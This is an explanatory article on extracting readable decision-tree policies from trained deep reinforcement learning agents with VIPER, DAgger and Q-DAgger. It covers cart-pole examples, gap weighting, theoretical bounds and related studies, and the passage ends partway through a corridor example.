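# Extracting decision-tree policies from deep reinforcement learning agents with VIPER and its successors

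## What it means to extract a decision tree from a trained agent

Decision-tree extraction turns an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning into a set of if-then rules. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. It is "deep" when a neural network picks the actions. Such networks can play games and steer robots well, but a person can learn almost nothing about their behaviour by reading their numerical weights. Extraction leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a simpler model, the decision tree, to reproduce its choices. The network is called the teacher, oracle or expert, and the tree is called the student. The standard method is VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy ExtRaction), which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*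 (2018).

### States, actions and values

Cart-pole is the usual first example in reinforcement learning. A simulated cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to it, and the task is to keep the pole from falling over. *Cart Pole*, a page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a library of test environments, gives the rules. At every time step the agent receives the state, which consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right, and each step earns a reward of 1. The episode (one attempt from start to finish) ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from upright, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the episode reaches the time limit. The limit is 500 steps in the current version and 200 in the older one; 200 is also the maximum in the experiments of Bastani and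 colleagues.

The return is the total reward over an episode. A pole that falls on step 60 gives a return of 60. Many textbooks discount rewards, so later ones add less to the total, but the VIPER paper uses the plain sum over a fixed number of steps T.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while other policies give a probability for each action. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a policy doesn't need to remember earlier states or actions. A neural network that takes the four cart-pole numbers as input and outputs "left" or "right" is a policy. A decision tree with the same inputs and outputs is also a policy, so it can replace the network.

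Two further quantities measure how good a situation is. The state value V(s) is the return to expect from state s onward when a given policy acts throughout. The action value Q(s,a) is the return to expect when the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have done, and the policy acts from then on. In the notation of Bastani and colleagues, with R(s) for the reward in state s, P(s,a,s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and t for the time step,

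$$V_t(s) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s,\pi(s),s')\,V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$Q_t(s,a) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s')$$

where π(s) is the policy's own action in s and the value after the last step is zero. The formulas differ in one place only, the first action. It follows that V(s) equals Q(s,a) when a is the action the policy would have taken anyway.

A state's value is the average return from that state, and it depends on the policy being followed. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of a state with three possible trajectories, whose returns are 5, 10 and −5. Under a policy that leads to them 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the time, the state's value is 0.5. Under another policy that leads to them 20, 70 and 10 per cent of the time, its value is 7.5. In tree extraction, V and Q always refer to the teacher's policy.

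In the cart example, suppose 100 steps remain and the teacher would keep the pole up for all of them, so V(s) = 100. If the pole is almost upright, the teacher can correct a push in the wrong direction on the next step, so Q(s,left) and Q(s,right) are both 100. Now suppose the pole leans so far to the right that a push to the left ends the episode at once. Then Q(s,right) is still 100, but Q(s,left) is 1, the reward for the single step taken. The numbers are invented, but the rules are Gymnasium's. VIPER makes heavy use of this difference between states.

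### Decision trees and how CART grows them

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions. In the trees at issue here each question compares one feature of the state with a fixed threshold, and the answer determines which question comes next. The questions end at a leaf, and the leaf holds an action. An invented tree for cart-pole might look like this, with negative numbers for left and angles in radians:

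```
pole angular velocity <= 0
    pole angle <= 0.05    -> push left
    pole angle >  0.05    -> push right
pole angular velocity > 0
    pole angle <= -0.05   -> push left
    pole angle >  -0.05   -> push right
```

In a sample starting state from Gymnasium's documentation, the pole angle is about −0.056 and the angular velocity is about −0.063, so the pole leans left and is falling further left. The first test sends this state to the upper half of the tree, and the second sends it to the first leaf, whose action is a push to the left. This brings the cart back under the pole.

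Depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the top of the tree to a leaf, which is two here. The node count includes both tests and leaves, so this tree, with three tests and four leaves, has seven nodes. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, and a tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes. The tests divide the state space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and the tree assigns one action to each box.

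Somebody has to choose the features and the thresholds. The usual algorithm is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which dates from 1984. It takes a table of examples with known answers; for a tree policy, each row is a state and the answer is the action to take there. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to a widely used Python implementation, sets out the procedure. CART starts with all the examples in one group and measures how mixed their actions are. The common measure is Gini impurity,

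$$H(D) = \sum_k p_k\,(1-p_k)$$

where p_k is the share of examples in group D whose action is k. The impurity is zero when every example in the group has the same action, and for two actions it reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even split. It is also the probability that two examples drawn at random, with replacement, have different actions.

CART then tries out candidate splits. A split consists of a feature j and a threshold t, and it sends examples with feature j at or below t to one side and the rest to the other. The score of the split is the impurity of the two sides, weighted by their size:

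$$G(D,j,t) = \frac{n_{\text{left}}}{n}\,H(D_{\text{left}}) + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n}\,H(D_{\text{right}})$$

CART uses the split with the lowest score as the test at that node. For example, if six of ten states have the action "left" and four have "right", their impurity is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. One threshold on the pole's angle puts five "left" states on one side, and one "left" and four "right" states on the other. The impurities of the two sides are 0 and 0.32, so the score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. CART prefers this split to a threshold on the cart's position that separates four "left" and two "right" states from two of each, which has a score of about 0.47, hardly better than no split.

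The algorithm then repeats the search inside each of the two groups until the tree reaches a maximum depth or the groups become too small to divide. Each leaf takes the most common action among its examples. The procedure is greedy because it picks the best split at each node and never revisits that choice, even if a worse first split would have allowed a better tree overall. Practitioners accept this because finding the optimal tree is NP-complete, so exact search becomes impractical as the problem grows.

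### Why people want a tree

The most obvious reason to extract a decision tree is that a person can read it. To find out why a tree policy pushed left, a reader follows the path for that state and checks the two or three comparisons along it. With a small tree, the reader can also work out by hand what the policy would do in a situation that has never come up. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) divides interpretable policies into those that are readable from the start and surrogate models that imitate an opaque agent. Of the works it classifies, 17 build a decision-tree surrogate, including VIPER, and another 10 learn a tree policy without an opaque agent to imitate.

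Bastani and colleagues had a different reason for extracting trees. They wanted policies that a computer can prove things about, hence the word "verifiable" in their title. Their clearest example is a toy version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must keep a bouncing ball in play. The teacher network and the extracted tree, which had 31 nodes, both achieved the maximum score. Because the tree gives one fixed action per box of states and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, the claim "the ball never gets past the paddle" reduces to a large formula of linear inequalities that an automatic solver can test. Despite the tree's perfect score, the solver found that if the ball starts close to one side, the paddle can jitter back and forth and let it through. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree to force a safer action in that region,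 and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each run took under five seconds. The proof applies only to the tree, so it helps only someone who is prepared to run the tree in place of the network.

Both reasons depend on the tree's size. On one version of cart-pole, in which the cart must also travel to the right, Bastani and colleagues found that a tree with three nodes (a single test and two leaves) achieves the full return of 200. Their tree for the Atari game Pong has 769 nodes, and their tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 9,757. A computer can still evaluate a tree of that size very quickly, but no one will understand how the robot behaves by reading nearly five thousand leaves.

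### Why copy a network instead of training the tree

Training a tree directly by trial and error would be simpler than extracting it from a network, but the way deep reinforcement learning improves a policy does not work on ordinary trees. It changes every weight slightly in the direction that raises the expected return, and it needs a derivative to find that direction. A tree's threshold test is a step function. Moving the threshold on the pole's angle from 0.050 to 0.051 leaves the tree's action unchanged in almost every state and flips it abruptly in the few states between the two values. The derivative of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so it cannot show which way to move the threshold. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason trees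 are rare in the field. CART avoids the problem because it uses no derivatives, but it needs examples with known answers. Trial and error supplies only rewards, so the trained network acts as a teacher and supplies the answers.

Bastani and colleagues tested fitted Q iteration, an older way of learning tree policies directly, which repeatedly refits the tree as experience comes in. On cart-pole, it reached a return of 104.3 after 200,000 episodes, while VIPER's trees achieve 200. This is one baseline on one task, tested by the researchers who proposed VIPER, but cart-pole is one of the easiest control problems.

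Training a tree policy directly is easier now than it was in 2018, and the claim in older papers that it cannot be done no longer holds. Silva and colleagues made the whole tree differentiable so that gradient updates could reach every part of it, and reported discrete trees with average rewards up to seven times those of a tree trained in one batch. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps ordinary trees and improves them step by step with the heuristics used to fit regression trees. SYMPOL, the method of *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), uses hard threshold tests whenever the tree acts and lets the gradient pass through them during the update, although strictly no gradient exists there. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the same approach for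 PPO, a common algorithm for training deep agents.

*SPOT* (2025), which proposes optimising tree policies directly, points to an "imitation gap" as a problem with copying itself. The best policy that fits in a small tree may behave quite differently from the best policy without a size limit, so a tree trained to copy the teacher can perform worse than the best tree of its size. Copying still has the advantage that it works on an already trained agent and needs only that agent's actions and action values.

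Using a large model to train a simpler one comes from model compression, or distillation, which researchers had developed for ordinary prediction tasks since the mid-2000s. Bastani and colleagues took from that work the view that deep networks do well because they are easier to train, not because simpler models cannot represent the same solution.

### The VIPER loop

VIPER adapts DAgger (dataset aggregation), an earlier imitation method that also collects data over many rounds. It needs the teacher, the teacher's action values, and an environment to run episodes in. The user chooses the number of rounds N and the number of episodes per round M; for Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 episodes. VIPER also uses the gap weight of a state, which is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s,a) over all actions. This is the most return that one wrong action in that state can lose if the teacher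 acts afterwards. A state with a large gap weight is called a critical state. In the cart-pole example above, the gap weight is 0 for the upright pole and 99 for the leaning one.

1. Run the current policy for M episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, and the current policy is the teacher itself. In every later round it is the tree from the round before.
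2. Relabel the states: next to each one, write the action the teacher would take there, whatever the current policy did.
3. Add these pairs of state and action to the dataset, which keeps the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the dataset at random, with the probability of each pair proportional to the gap weight of its state.
5. Fit a new tree to the training set with CART.
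6. Go back to step 1 with the new tree as the current policy, until there are N trees.
7. Compare the N trees and keep the one that performs best, which need not be the last.

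## Collecting states and relabelling them with the teacher's actions

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to copy a teacher. It records each state the teacher visits over some episodes and the action it takes there, then fits a tree to this data once. This treats imitation as an ordinary prediction task, in which the tree's error is the share of the teacher's states where the tree picks a different action.

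In control, unlike in ordinary prediction tasks such as labelling photographs, a policy's action helps determine the next state. Suppose a cloned cart-pole tree pushes the wrong way once. The pole now leans further than it ever did under the teacher, which would have corrected the lean earlier, so the table has no examples of such a state. The tree still gives an action, because its outermost boxes extend indefinitely, but no data support it. Another wrong push is likely, and it would take the cart still further from the states in the table.

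Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed this in the game Super Mario Bros. Their teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and their student was made up of simple linear classifiers that read features of the screen. The cloned student often got stuck against obstacles because the teacher always jumped from some distance away, so its episodes contained no examples of Mario standing right next to one. More episodes from the teacher did not help. The same happened in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a human steered as the teacher. The training laps were all very similar, so the student did not learn how to recover from its own mistakes.

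### How errors grow with the length of the episode

Suppose a student errs in 0.1 per cent of the states its teacher visits, and after its first error it errs at every later step. Over 200 steps it would average 18.8 wrong actions, compared with 0.2 if errors did not lead to further errors. Over 400 steps it would average 70.5, so doubling the episode length nearly quadruples the errors.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind. In the notation of the DAgger paper,

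$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where π* is the teacher, π is the student, T is the number of steps and J is the total cost of an episode, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. The error ε is the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher in the states the teacher visits. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of T. For an episode of 200 steps and an error of 0.5 per cent, T²ε is 200. A tree that agrees with the teacher in 99.5 per cent of the teacher's states could therefore, in the worst case, lose everything.

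A better bound applies to the student's error in the states that the student itself visits. If that error is ε, and one wrong action costs at most u when the teacher acts afterwards, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The proof compares episodes in which the student acts for the first t steps and the teacher acts for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes who chooses the action at that step. This reduces the total reward by at most u if the student and teacher disagree there, and not at all if they agree. It takes T such changes to go from an episode played entirely by the teacher to one played entirely by the student, so the total loss of reward is at most uTε. The student plays every step before the handover, so only disagreements in states the student reaches count towards this bound.

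The number u is the largest gap weight among the states the student reaches. If the teacher can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If one mistake can lose the reward for the rest of the episode, u is about as large as T and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. DAgger ignores the fact that mistakes matter more in some states than in others, and VIPER weights states to account for it.

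### Who acts in each round of DAgger

The states the student visits cannot be collected in advance, because they depend on the student, which depends on the data. DAgger therefore alternates between running the student and refitting it. Its rounds follow the VIPER loop, except that DAgger fits each new student to the whole dataset instead of a sample drawn by gap weight. At each step of round i in DAgger, the teacher chooses the action with probability β_i, and the current student chooses it otherwise.

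The mixing parameter β normally starts at 1, so the teacher plays the first round and no initial student is needed. After that, β can fall gradually, for instance to 0.5 and then 0.25, or drop straight to 0. Lowering it gradually keeps the first, poor students from filling the dataset with states that later students will never reach. Ross and colleagues compared schedules on Mario, where a complete stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units when β was halved each round and 2,980 when it dropped straight to 0. They suggest that the immediate drop produced many early records of Mario stuck in one place, while under halving an occasional action by the teacher freed him. When β fell by only a tenth each round, the student improved much more slowly and was still improving when the experiment ended after 20 rounds. The difference between the two faster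 schedules is small, and the researchers say that dropping β straight to 0 often works best in practice.

VIPER uses the immediate handover. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 episodes on Atari Pong. The teacher played the first 10 episodes and successive trees played the other 790, but the teacher labelled the states from all 800.

On Super Tux Kart, DAgger stopped the student from falling off the track, which extra laps by the human had failed to do. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 states. The student almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after 15.

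### Why the old data stay, and what the guarantee covers

Refitting the student on only the newest states could make it alternate between different mistakes. For example, a tree might balance the pole well but let the cart drift to the edge of the track. The next round would then consist largely of states near the edge, and a tree fitted to these alone may no longer balance the pole in the middle. A tree fitted to all the data in the table has to handle both regions.

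Ross and colleagues tested something close to this with SEARN, an older method that mixes each new policy into the previous ones. At its most extreme setting, the newest policy replaces all the earlier ones. This setting was unstable on Mario but did about as well as DAgger on a handwriting task. In the handwriting task, the student's earlier guesses affected only a small part of its next input, so the data changed little from round to round.

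Refitting on everything so far has a name in the theory of online learning, "follow the leader": in each round, choose whatever would have worked best in all the rounds up to now. The guarantee for DAgger comes from this theory. Let ℓ_i(π) be the error of policy π on the states of round i, and let π̂_i be the student that was current in that round. The regret after N rounds is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;-\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)$$

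The left-hand term is the average error of the successive students, each on its own round. The right-hand term, ε_N, is the average error of the single policy that is best for all rounds together. The difference between them is the regret, and a learning method is "no-regret" if the regret shrinks to zero as N grows. At least one student does no worse than the average, so its error is at most ε_N plus the regret. (The round in which the teacher plays adds a term that shrinks as 1/N.) This error is measured on states that the student itself visited, as the uTε bound requires.

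The argument has gaps when applied to trees. The proof needs a strongly convex loss, roughly one with a single lowest point and no flat stretches, and a tree's loss is not strongly convex. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and describe refitting with CART as a heuristic. CART is also greedy, so it may not find the best tree for the data. Finally, ε_N can be large if no tree of the permitted size fits the teacher well, and the guarantee then still holds but is of little use.

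The number of rounds doesn't match the theory either. With a fixed number of episodes per round, the theorem of Ross and colleagues requires on the order of T² rounds, where T is the number of steps in an episode. For a 200-step episode that is 40,000 rounds, before any constant factors, while VIPER used 80 on Pong. The support for using DAgger with trees therefore comes from experiments.

### Whether the extra rounds pay off

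The largest comparison is in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025). They extracted about 40,000 students from existing deep agents, using behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger, the weighted version of DAgger on which VIPER builds. They divided a fixed number of samples among the rounds, so extra rounds did not add data. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on classic control tasks such as cart-pole and on simulated robots. But the scores combine results for ordinary trees, linear policies, small neural networks and oblique trees, whose tests use several features at once. They are good evidence that training on states the student visits helps simple students in general, but they do not show how much it helps trees alone.

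Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) found a narrower benefit in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*. They trained students to assign arriving patients to physicians, using optimisation programs as teachers. DAgger brought a meaningful gain mainly when the teacher had full information, including information the student would not have. When the teacher faced the same uncertainty as the student, fitting the student once already worked well. The Mario experiment fits this pattern, since the planner there could read the game's internal state and the student could not. But assigning patients is very different from balancing a pole, so the result is better read as evidence that DAgger's advantage varies than as a rule about when to use it.

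Foster, Block and Misra (2024) also challenged the theory in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showing that the T² penalty comes partly from how researchers had measured the student's error. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability the student gives to the teacher's action and not just on whether its top choice is right. For a deterministic teacher that uses the same rule at every time step, the lost return then grows only in proportion to T, and interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, longer episodes did not increase the normalised loss.

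Foster and colleagues' main analysis assumes that the set of possible students contains the teacher. A large neural network may come close to meeting that condition when the teacher is another network, but a tree with a few dozen leaves does not. They extend their guarantees to students that cannot match the teacher but leave a thorough study of that case to others. For small trees, then, their result weakens the traditional argument for DAgger, but there is still reason to collect the states the student visits.

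### How many rounds, and how many episodes in each

With only one round, the method is behaviour cloning. With more, the user has to choose between many short rounds and a few long ones for a fixed total number of episodes. In the analysis of Ross and colleagues, the sampling error depends on the total number of episodes, while the regret depends on the number of rounds. This favours many short rounds as long as refitting is fast, as it usually is with CART. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds on Pong and did not try other numbers, so 80 worked but may not be the best number.

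Late rounds change the dataset less than early ones. If all episodes are equally long, round 2 supplies half of the data collected so far, while round 80 supplies 1.25 per cent. A mistake that first appears late in training may therefore have little effect on the next tree. Dropping the oldest data would give recent states more influence, but it would risk the swings described above. It would also remove states visited by poor early trees, which a small student would otherwise use some of its limited nodes to fit. The Mario results suggest that letting the teacher act some of the time in the early rounds could also help.

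Recent work usually keeps some of the teacher's states as well as the student's. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), which extracts a decision tree as a step towards describing an agent's behaviour in words, combines states from both. In *The Blindfolded Controller*, Khan, Dixit and colleagues (2026) start with cloning, then add DAgger rounds, keep all the data and choose the student that performs best on validation episodes. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026), which trains a robot hand to grasp objects, follows 43 rounds of cloning data with 33 rounds of DAgger on states that the teacher and student visited. The DAgger rounds added more than 70 million steps. Both 2026 studies train neural network students, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much data a tree needs.

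Data from other sources can help when consulting the teacher takes a lot of time or resources. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) proposes a way to add previously recorded data to interactive imitation when the teacher's data are limited. A neural-network teacher can label a state with very little computation, so VIPER is usually limited more by the time needed to run episodes than by labelling.

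### What to record as the teacher's action

VIPER is defined for a deterministic teacher, but many deep agents sample their actions from a probability distribution. Someone extracting a tree from such an agent must decide how to label each collected state.

One option is to sample the label from the teacher's action probabilities, as the teacher does when it acts. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), which applies DAgger to agents built on large language models, defines the teacher's label this way. For a tree, this sampling adds label noise. Suppose the teacher goes left with probability 0.7 and right otherwise in a small region, and five states from that region end up in one leaf. There is a 16 per cent chance that most of the five labels are "right". A deep tree may also add tests that separate the "left" labels from the "right" ones, although they differ only by chance.

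Recording the most probable action avoids this noise. Khan and colleagues do this, and the robotics studies do something similar for continuous actions. For example, *Athena-WBC* (2026), on controlling a humanoid robot, trains the student to match the mean of the teacher's action distribution. But the student then copies a different policy from the teacher's. If the cart-pole teacher goes left with probability 0.51 everywhere near the upright position, it balances its pushes almost evenly, but its most probable action is always "left". A tree that copies that action will push the cart steadily to one side until it leaves that region. It therefore makes sense to check, before extraction, whether the teacher's return falls when it always takes its most probable action.

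One can also record the teacher's action probabilities and fit a regression tree, whose leaves store average probabilities instead of majority votes. The two methods can lead to different actions. For example, a leaf might contain three states in which the teacher's probability of going left is 0.51 and two in which it is 0.05. A majority vote over the most probable actions gives "left", by three to two, but the average probability of "left" is only 0.33, so the regression tree goes right. Averaging gives more influence to states in which the teacher strongly prefers one action, which is useful only if a strong preference means that the choice matters.

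Ties cause a similar problem even with a deterministic teacher. When two actions are equally good, tiny numerical differences in the network determine which one it takes, and the border between them can be highly irregular. The tree then needs many tests to copy a distinction that has no effect on the return. If all actions in a state are equally good, the state's gap weight is zero and VIPER never draws it for training. But the gap weight is large when two actions are equally good and a third is disastrous. In Pong, for example, "up" and "stay" might both save the ball while "down" loses it. The tree is then penalised in full for choosing "stay" where the teacher chose "up". Bastani and colleagues give no rule for ties. A simple one is to record the same action, say "stay", whenever its action value is within a small margin of the best.

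### Labels in states unfamiliar to the teacher

Relabelling requires a teacher that can give an action in any state, including those it would never have reached by itself. A network outputs an action for every state, but the action may be poor in states that were rare in its training. In the cart-pole task, for example, a teacher that kept the pole near upright for most of its training may have seen few states where the cart is moving fast towards the edge, and an early tree can easily reach them. The teacher's label for such a state may be close to arbitrary, and the action values that VIPER uses to weight the state may also be wrong.

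None of the bounds above rules this out, because they compare the student only with the teacher. If the teacher acts poorly in those states, a perfect copy will too. A direct test is to let trees play, hand control to the teacher at various points and measure the return it collects from there. Its labels in those states are worth copying if it recovers. If it fails where another policy would succeed, training the teacher further will help more than running more rounds for the tree.

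Relabelling is more complicated when the teacher's choice depends on recent history. Khan and colleagues' teacher takes as input a description of the situation that can include the last few steps, and when they relabel a state, they build this description from the student's own episode. Similarly, if the teacher is a network that takes several successive video frames as input, those frames must come from the episode the tree played.

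### What the tree can see

The teacher and student do not need the same inputs. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a deep Q-network as the teacher, which estimates the value of each action from the pixels on the screen. A tree that tests individual pixels would be very hard to read, so they extracted the position and velocity of the ball from the images, along with the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. At each step the teacher gets the image and the tree gets these quantities. The row in the table pairs the quantities with the action the teacher chose.

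The extraction gives the tree the ball's velocity, which a single image does not show and the network had to learn to work out. The tree cannot use anything missing from the list, such as the position of the opponent's paddle. If the teacher acts differently in two moments that differ only in that position, the tree must get one of them wrong, regardless of its depth or the amount of training data. This did no visible harm in Pong, where the tree and the teacher both reached the maximum score of 21. Bastani and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most proofs about a controller require a description of the world in such quantities anyway.

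Robotics researchers use the same separation between teacher and student observations on purpose. In both *Dr. Grasp-RL* and *Athena-WBC*, the teacher has privileged observations from the simulator, while the student gets only what will be available on the real robot. Relabelling gives the student the teacher's actions but not the information behind them. When the right action depends on that information, the best the student can do is pick the action that suits most of the situations it cannot tell apart.

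The choice of features also affects the size of the tree. For example, suppose the rule is "move up if the ball is above the paddle". If the heights of the ball and paddle are separate features, the border between "up" and "down" is a diagonal line. The tree can only approximate this line with a staircase of boxes, and each refinement adds nodes. If the difference between the two heights is added as a feature, a single test expresses the rule exactly. A tree's small size and readability may therefore depend as much on the choice of features as on the teacher's policy.

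## Weighting states by the cost of a wrong action

A tree with a limited number of nodes will disagree with its teacher in some states, and how much harm this does depends on the state. DAgger counts every disagreement as one error. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the teacher holds the wheel straight, which is easy to copy, so a student that drives off the cliff immediately can agree with the teacher almost all the time.

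In Q-DAgger, the method behind VIPER, Bastani and colleagues count the return that an error loses instead of the error itself.

### The return that one action loses

The loss of a student π in state s is the teacher's state value minus the teacher's action value for the action the student picks:

$$\ell_t(s,\pi) = V_t(s) - Q_t(s,\pi(s))$$

The loss is zero when the student and teacher agree. In the earlier cart-pole example, with 100 steps remaining, pushing the wrong way has a loss of 0 when the pole is upright and 99 when it is about to fall. The loss can be negative, because the teacher is not perfect and the student's action may be better.

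Bastani and colleagues average this loss over the T steps of an episode and over the states the student reaches at each step:

$$\ell(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{(\pi)}}\big[\ell_t(s,\pi)\big]$$

Here d_t is the distribution of the student's state at step t. Lemma 2.1 in their paper connects this average to the return:

$$T\,\ell(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\pi^*)$$

J is the negative of the expected return, so the right-hand side is the teacher's expected return minus the student's. The losses along the student's own episodes therefore add up to exactly the return lost when the student replaces the teacher.

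The proof takes three steps. First, write out Q in the definition of the loss. The action value is the reward in the current state plus the teacher's value in the next one, so the expected loss at step t is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_t(s_t) - R(s_t) - V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big]$$

The student's action leads to the next state s_{t+1}, which is also the state in which the student makes its next choice. When the losses are summed over all steps, every teacher value after the first therefore appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The value after the last step is zero, so the sum equals V_0(s_0), the teacher's return from the start, minus the rewards that make up the student's return.

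DAgger's analysis uses the same idea, moving the handover from student to teacher one step later at a time. Its bound assigns the largest possible loss, u, to every disagreement, while the lemma uses the actual loss from each one.

For example, suppose a cart-pole student pushes the wrong way 40 times in the first 100 steps, always while the pole is upright, and loses no reward as a result. On the next step the pole is about to fall, and the student pushes the wrong way again, which ends the episode. The student's return is 101 and the teacher's is 200. The last error accounts for the entire difference, so it has a loss of 99, while each of the 40 earlier errors has a loss of 0.

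### From a loss to a weight

The lemma gives the right quantity to minimise, but an ordinary classifier can't minimise it directly. A classifier learns from examples labelled with the correct action and treats all wrong actions as equally wrong, while the true loss depends on which wrong action the student takes. Bastani and colleagues also note that this loss is in general not convex.

They therefore replace it with an upper bound based on the gap weight, which in symbols is

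$$\tilde\ell_t(s) = V_t(s) - \min_a Q_t(s,a)$$

and for every student

$$\ell_t(s,\pi) \;\le\; \tilde\ell_t(s)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\pi(s)\ne\pi^*(s)]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the student disagrees with the teacher and 0 otherwise. If they agree, both sides are zero. If they disagree, the student's action has at least the value of the worst action, so it cannot lose more than the gap weight. The right-hand side is an ordinary classification error multiplied by a number that depends only on the state. Any algorithm that accepts weighted examples can work with that. VIPER draws states at random in proportion to their weights, which gives the same result on average, apart from a constant factor.

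The weights can change which split CART chooses. For example, the teacher might go left in five of ten states and right in the other five. Two of the "right" states are critical and have a gap weight of 20, while the other eight states each have a weight of 1. A split on the cart's position separates the three ordinary "right" states from the rest, and a split on the pole's angle separates the two critical states from the rest. Without weights, the position split has a Gini score of 0.29 and the angle split 0.38, so CART chooses the position. The larger group then contains five "left" states and two "right" ones, so its leaf becomes "left" and the tree gets both critical states wrong. With weights, the scores are 0.19 and 0.08, so CART chooses the angle. The tree now gets three states wrong instead of two, but the total weight of its errors is 3 instead of 40.

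### What the guarantee covers

Theorem 2.2 in the paper is the counterpart of DAgger's guarantee. Let ε_N be the smallest gap-weighted error that any single policy in the permitted class achieves on the states from all N rounds. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, one of the N students satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1)$$

where the last term grows at most logarithmically. The corresponding term in the bound of Ross and colleagues is uTε_N, with ε_N as the plain, unweighted error. In cart-pole u is about as large as T, so this term grows with T².

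Suppose an episode has 200 steps, u is 199, and the best student disagrees with the teacher in 2 per cent of states. DAgger's bound then allows a loss of 199 × 200 × 0.02 = 796, which is useless because the student can lose at most 200 points. If all the disagreements are in states with a gap weight of 1, the Q-DAgger bound allows a loss of 4. If they are in states with a gap weight of 100, it allows a loss of 400, which is also useless.

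The new bound still depends on u through the weights, which are now inside the training error, as Bastani and colleagues point out. No gap weight exceeds u, so the new bound is never worse than the old one, but it is better only if the student can be accurate in the critical states. Whether a tree of a given size can do that depends on the task and the teacher, and there is no theorem for determining this in advance.

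The number of rounds required is also large, on the order of ℓ_max²T², where ℓ_max is the largest weighted loss. With ℓ_max and T both near 200, that is about 1.6 billion rounds, before logarithmic factors and constants. The weighting does not cause this, since Ross and colleagues' own bound on the return requires u²T² rounds when each round has only a few episodes.

More importantly, the theorem covers Q-DAgger but not VIPER. Q-DAgger replaces the 0-or-1 error with a convex upper bound, such as the hinge loss used to train linear classifiers. Trees have no such convex loss, so refitting with CART falls outside this guarantee for the same reasons it falls outside DAgger's. A NeurIPS reviewer asked Bastani and colleagues to discuss how VIPER's heuristics affect the theoretical result, but the published paper gives no bound for them.

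VIPER also simplifies the weights. In the theorem, V and Q depend on the time step, so a pole that is about to fall has a gap weight of 99 with 100 steps remaining but 9 with 10 remaining. VIPER assumes that the teacher and its action values do not change over time, so a state gets the same weight whenever it occurs. Bastani and colleagues consider this assumption realistic, and it is for most trained networks, since few take the time step as an input.

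### A corridor with two exits

The paper includes a small example in which choosing a policy by counting its errors gives the wrong one. In the version here, the paper's parameters are k = 9, T = 30 and α = 0.5. An agent starts on square 0 of a corridor whose squares are numbered from −9 to 9, and it can move left, right or down. Moving down from square −8 leads to a room with a reward of 30, and reaching square 9 gives a reward of 29.5. The episode ends when the agent receives either reward, walks out at the left end, or tries a move that is not available on its square.

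The teacher walks left eight times, then moves down and collects a reward of 30. The student must be one of two policies, "always left" or "always right".

"Always left" matches the teacher for eight moves, goes left instead of down on square −8, then matches the teacher again and leaves the corridor with no reward. "Always right" differs from the teacher on every square from 0 to 8 but collects a reward of 29.5 at the other end.

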